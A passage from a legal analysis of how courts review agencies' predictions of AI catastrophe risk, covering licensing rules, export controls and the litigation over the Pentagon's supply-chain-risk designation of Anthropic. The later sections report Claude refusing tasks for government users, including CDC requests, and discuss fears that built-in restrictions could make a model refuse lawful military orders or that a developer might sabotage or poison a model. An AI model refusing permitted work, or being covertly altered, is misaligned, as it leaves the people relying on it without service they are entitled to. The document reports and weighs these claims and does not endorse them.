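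But an agency should be able to justify more of a decision about AI than the Commission could about nuclear waste. The Commission could not observe a repository for 250,000 years, while an agency can learn a good deal about a new model by testing it. Vermeule himself says that waiting for information is worth more when a decision is hard to reverse. An agency that refuses a license this year can grant it next year, but it cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once a developer has published them. Even if nothing can justify a particular α, the agency can state which one it chose, which would expose the policy choice that Elliott and Meazell feared agencies would hide.

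These scholars also disagree about what courts do. Elliott thought in 2021 that the doctrine was fading, and he cited Meazell's finding that the extreme deference of the early years had become more measured. In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Gersen and Vermeule counted 64 Supreme Court decisions since the 1982 term on claims that an agency had acted arbitrarily, and found that agencies had lost only five. They concluded that "we live in the era of *Baltimore Gas*," not of *State Farm*.

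Their count is less decisive than it looks, because the justices choose which cases to hear, and agencies did somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit. But *Seven County* has since moved the law closer to their view. Even they would have courts strike down a decision for which an agency had no reasons.

### Whether judges would do worse

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, doubts that agencies are good at judging small chances of enormous harm. In 2000 a government laboratory started a particle collider after one risk model gave a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 of creating a particle that, in theory, might eventually destroy the Earth. The laboratory's reviewers called this "a comfortable margin of error," though they later lowered the figure to 1 in 100,000. Johnson contrasts these odds with the one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person that often prompts federal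 regulators to act against private companies. He blames self-interest and ordinary psychological biases, and suggests that generalist judges might do better.

The agencies Johnson discusses were judging their own experiments. An agency that licenses a company's model has less reason than they did to play down the danger, unless the government wants the model for itself.

Gersen and Vermeule argue, on the other side, that specialists know things they cannot easily explain to a judge. Their argument is more persuasive for running tests than for forecasting catastrophe. People usually acquire such knowledge by seeing how their earlier judgments turned out, and nobody has had that experience with AI catastrophes.

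Elliott describes judges' job as checking that the agency considered the issue in depth, explained its reasoning, had a decent amount of scientific support and documented that support so that others could revisit it. Judges can do this without producing a better forecast. He also suspects that they like deference because it spares them tedious work for the same salary. Their limited knowledge is a good reason not to replace an agency's number with their own, but they can still ask how the agency arrived at it.

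### Two rules from the same estimates

Suppose Congress requires a license to release a frontier model and tells an agency to refuse the license if release would pose an "unreasonable risk" of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Congress leaves the agency to decide what is unreasonable. The agency's staff put the chance of such a catastrophe from the current generation of models anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percent.

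- **Rule A** adopts 1 percent, calls that unreasonable and refuses the license.
- **Rule B** enters zero and bars the examiners who handle individual applications from revisiting it.

Johnson's method of multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 100 expected deaths at the staff's lowest estimate, 10,000 at 1 percent and 100,000 at the highest. Under Vermeule's weighting, Rule A's figure corresponds to an α of about 0.1, which gives the most pessimistic estimate a tenth of the weight. Rule B's zero is below the most optimistic estimate, so no α between 0 and 1 produces it.

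Of the three factors that supported the Commission in 1983, only the frontier prediction clearly supports Rule A. The rule's purpose is not limited, because the 1 percent figure decides the application. The rule also lacks offsetting assumptions, though it may need them less, since any error would probably favor protection. *Benzene* would help the agency on this point, unless Congress had asked for the most accurate estimate.

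For Rule A to survive, the agency would have to explain in the record why it chose 1 percent from a range whose top estimate is a thousand times the bottom one. It could not simply say that 1 percent is the middle, because the midpoint is about 5 percent on an ordinary scale and about 0.3 percent on a logarithmic one. The agency could break the figure into steps, for example a 50 percent chance that the model is capable of causing the catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that its safeguards then fail, and a 10 percent chance that nobody stops it in time, which multiply to 1 percent.

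A challenger could attack each step, and a judge could follow the dispute. *Machine Rulemaking* similarly argues that a court could review a federal model of beluga whale numbers because its variables stood for real things, such as deaths from killer whales. The agency would also have to explain why 1 percent is unreasonable, and why a limited release or stricter safeguards would not be enough. The highway officials in *State Farm* lost because they had not considered that kind of alternative.

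Rule B looks much more like the 1983 rule. It settles a common question once, enters a zero, and stops examiners from reopening the question. *Thin Rationality Review* also supports the agency in one respect, since it finds no general legal duty to assume the worst under uncertainty. Kavanaugh's broad wording in *Seven County* would also help the agency if it applies outside NEPA.

But the resemblance is mostly in form. The Commission's zero-release assumption had a limited purpose because other proceedings were considering whether safe disposal was possible. Rule B would need a comparable proceeding on whether the country should accept the risk of AI catastrophe. Reactors of a given size also produce much the same waste, but according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a more advanced AI model may have abilities that nobody could readily predict. A single ruling for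 every model could therefore be out of date by the next application.

Rule B also lacks the 1983 table's overestimates unless the agency adds them. For instance, it could assume that criminals steal every licensed model and that all the model's safeguards fail. To offset the zero, the resulting overestimate of ordinary harms would have to be equivalent to at least 100 expected deaths, and far more if the higher staff estimates are right.

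The evidence is a bigger problem. The Commission's staff had modeled a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant, but this agency's staff think a catastrophe is possible and put its probability as high as 10 percent. Under *New York v. NRC*, an agency can ignore a harm's consequences only if the harm's probability is effectively zero. This agency would therefore have to explain in Rule B's record why it rejected every staff estimate, including the lowest. It would also need a way to reopen the question when a new model performs differently in tests.

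The agency could avoid part of this difficulty by entering 0.01 percent instead of zero. That figure is within its staff's range, so on Vermeule's view a court should not overturn it for being optimistic. But the agency's examiners would then have to count 100 expected deaths against each application, rather than none.

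## Whether courts can apply the case to current AI decisions

The licensing agency in that example had statutory authority and a record that judges could read. If Congress had given it no power over AI models, a court would throw out its rule however good the forecast was. If the law allowed no judicial review, no court would examine the forecast. Either way, *Baltimore Gas* would make no difference. Several of the US government's main AI decisions of 2026 face one of these obstacles. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, did get full review, and two courts reached opposite results.

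### Authority

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a 2015 EPA plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The EPA relied on its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for existing power plants. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance must point to "clear congressional authorization." He noted that the EPA had rarely used the provision, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program, and that the EPA had admitted that projecting trends across the electricity system took expertise it had not traditionally needed. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress gives expert agencies broad powers because it cannot foresee every problem.

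No federal statute clearly lets an agency license frontier models, so an agency that wanted to would have to stretch an older law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the major questions doctrine and related rules would require Congress to pass a new law. They discuss "approval regulation", under which developers would have to demonstrate safety before training a model, publishing its weights or letting customers use it online. Their precedents include the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design separately from its production, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors in two stages.

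A statute would not be enough if the agency then took years to write its rules. Mark and Scher see the limits on agency rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation, because AI advances faster than ordinary administrative procedure. Congress could let an AI agency issue temporary rules within weeks, but the agency would have to defend its predictions in court on whatever record it had assembled by then. The Commission, by contrast, took five years to move from the first Table S-3 to the final one, and in that time it gathered the testimony and modeling that later satisfied the justices.

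The major questions doctrine mainly restrains agencies that claim new powers. An agency that dismisses AI risk and does nothing usually claims no new power, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court presumed that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. NRDC could challenge the zero-release assumption because reactors needed licenses, which forced the Commission to make a decision. Frontier models don't need US government approval, so officials who quietly assume the risk is zero may leave no decision to challenge.

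### Voluntary testing

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has nonetheless ended up with a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for instance, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

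A request is hard to challenge under the APA, which generally allows review only of final agency action, meaning action that completes the agency's decisionmaking and has legal consequences. A company that voluntarily hands over a model, or delays a release because officials asked, has received no order. An outsider who thinks the testers missed a danger has even less to challenge. The record might also be unavailable. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose information about how the arrangement worked.

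But courts can sometimes review informal government action. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the finality test to a social media post. In the post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately." The government conceded that no statute authorized such a ban and argued that the post therefore could not have been a real order. Lin held that the post was final because it required compliance at once. But she found no final action by five civilian agencies that had only begun to stop using Anthropic's products. By that reasoning, a court could probably review an official's order that a developer not release a model or else lose its federal contracts, but probably not a request for more time.

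### Export controls

According to the same Lawfare analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The forced withdrawal was much closer to a license refusal than anything in the voluntary framework, but a court would have had little chance to assess the prediction behind it.

Commerce's main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts functions carried out under it from most of the APA. The exemption covers the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments, as well as sections 701 through 706, which provide for judicial review and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test. If the June action rested on that Act, Anthropic could not have used the APA to argue that officials had exaggerated the models' danger or ignored a milder remedy,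 so the exemption would protect Commerce more than any judicial deference could.

A company could still argue that Commerce had denied it due process or violated its freedom of speech, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to keep constitutional claims out of court. Mark and Scher recount *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which an academic challenged export licensing for an encryption program. A federal trial court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would weaken a developer's case against an order to withdraw a finished model.

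Restrictions on publishing AI research would face a much harder test. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as a classic prior restraint and to require a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The government would have to convince a judge that misaligned AI posed such a threat, so it could not rely on the judge deferring to its forecast.

A company could also claim that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or wholly outside its legal powers. The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger must show that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that such claims rarely succeed. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims but rejected its *ultra vires* challenge to a presidential directive. None of these routes involves reviewing whether an agency's technical prediction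 was reasonable.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

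On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the department relied on two statutes with different definitions. The company had to challenge the department's use of each statute in a different court.

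| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage covered information technology, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where the company could sue | federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
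| Result in 2026 | unlawful (August 27) | upheld (September 25) |

Section 3252 bars federal courts from reviewing actions "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of its determination. An article in Lawfare argued that those words might cover only the decision to withhold information. In this case the government filed its whole record publicly, and Lin reviewed the designation in full.

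### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin was reviewing a prediction that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The prediction rested on a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that new data might make the model "drift", and that the department would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party." He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, became more hostile in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation.

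Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it could not change, shut down or access a model once the military had installed it. The department and its contractors tested each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and said the difference was that it could not trust the company.

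Lin applied ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, using the *State Farm* test, and found three main faults:

- **The definition did not fit.** She read section 3252 as aimed at covert, hostile acts, and the department had not explained how an open contract dispute suggested sabotage. Congress passed the law in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service had used malware on a USB drive to compromise classified networks, according to Lawfare.
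- **The department had skipped required steps.** It asserted that milder measures were unavailable without discussing any. Its regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself.
- **The reasons appeared to be a pretext.** The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

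The last fault especially weakens a claim to deference, because a court can hardly defer to a prediction that the officials did not believe. Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company due process.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That concern is reasonable, and Lin left the department free to address it by choosing another supplier.

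### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, considered the broader risk that Claude might not do what the military needed. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into the model, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure how the model would perform.

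Section 4713 has its own standard of review, which largely repeats the APA's but also requires substantial support in the record or in classified evidence given to the court. Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. He also rejected the constitutional claims, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

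The two courts read similar evidence very differently. Lin discussed one case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She also found that the dispute over the military operation amounted to a question from one Anthropic executive, after which the company confirmed it had no objection.

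Katsas's theory is nevertheless harder to rebut than Michael's. A restriction that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery could cause a refusal during a battle even if the company has no access to the model by then. Testing might reveal such a refusal in advance, but nobody can test every situation.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 4713 did not require the department to call Anthropic an adversary, and "manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert." Whether openly disclosed safety restrictions count as manipulation is a question of law, so under *Loper Bright* courts do not defer to the department on it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different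 threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might get them excluded.

### National security and science

The government made what amounts to a *Baltimore Gas* argument to Lin. It told her that predicting supply chain risk was "within its area of special expertise" and that her review must therefore be "most deferential." Both phrases match O'Connor's, but the government did not include O'Connor's reference to the frontiers of science. Lin did not name the case in her answer, but wrote that even with maximum deference, the department had given no articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage.

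Katsas did not appeal to unsettled science when he summarized his holding. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that he saw balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

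Deference on national security has a different basis from deference on frontier science. Judges defer to military decisions because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and because officials may have secret information and little time. Those reasons would hold even if scientists understood Claude perfectly. Frontier-science deference depends on an agency's technical knowledge, so it should not extend to questions the agency cannot use that knowledge to answer.

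The judges' remarks at oral argument came closer to describing scientific uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box." But other companies' models are black boxes too, as the government conceded before Lin, so this uncertainty cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The department singled out Anthropic because it distrusted the company's leaders. Predicting whether executives will commit sabotage takes little knowledge of machine learning. Intelligence officers might be good at such predictions, but they did not write the assessment.

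The department would have a better claim to scientific deference on Katsas's theory. That theory involves a technical prediction that Claude's training might make it refuse a lawful order in an unfamiliar situation, and the department had tested the model. To receive deference under *Baltimore Gas*, the department would need to show what its tests found and why a serious risk remained.

### The request for rehearing

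On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Granting the request would normally set aside the panel's judgment. For now, the section 4713 designation stands, even though Lin has struck down the other designation.
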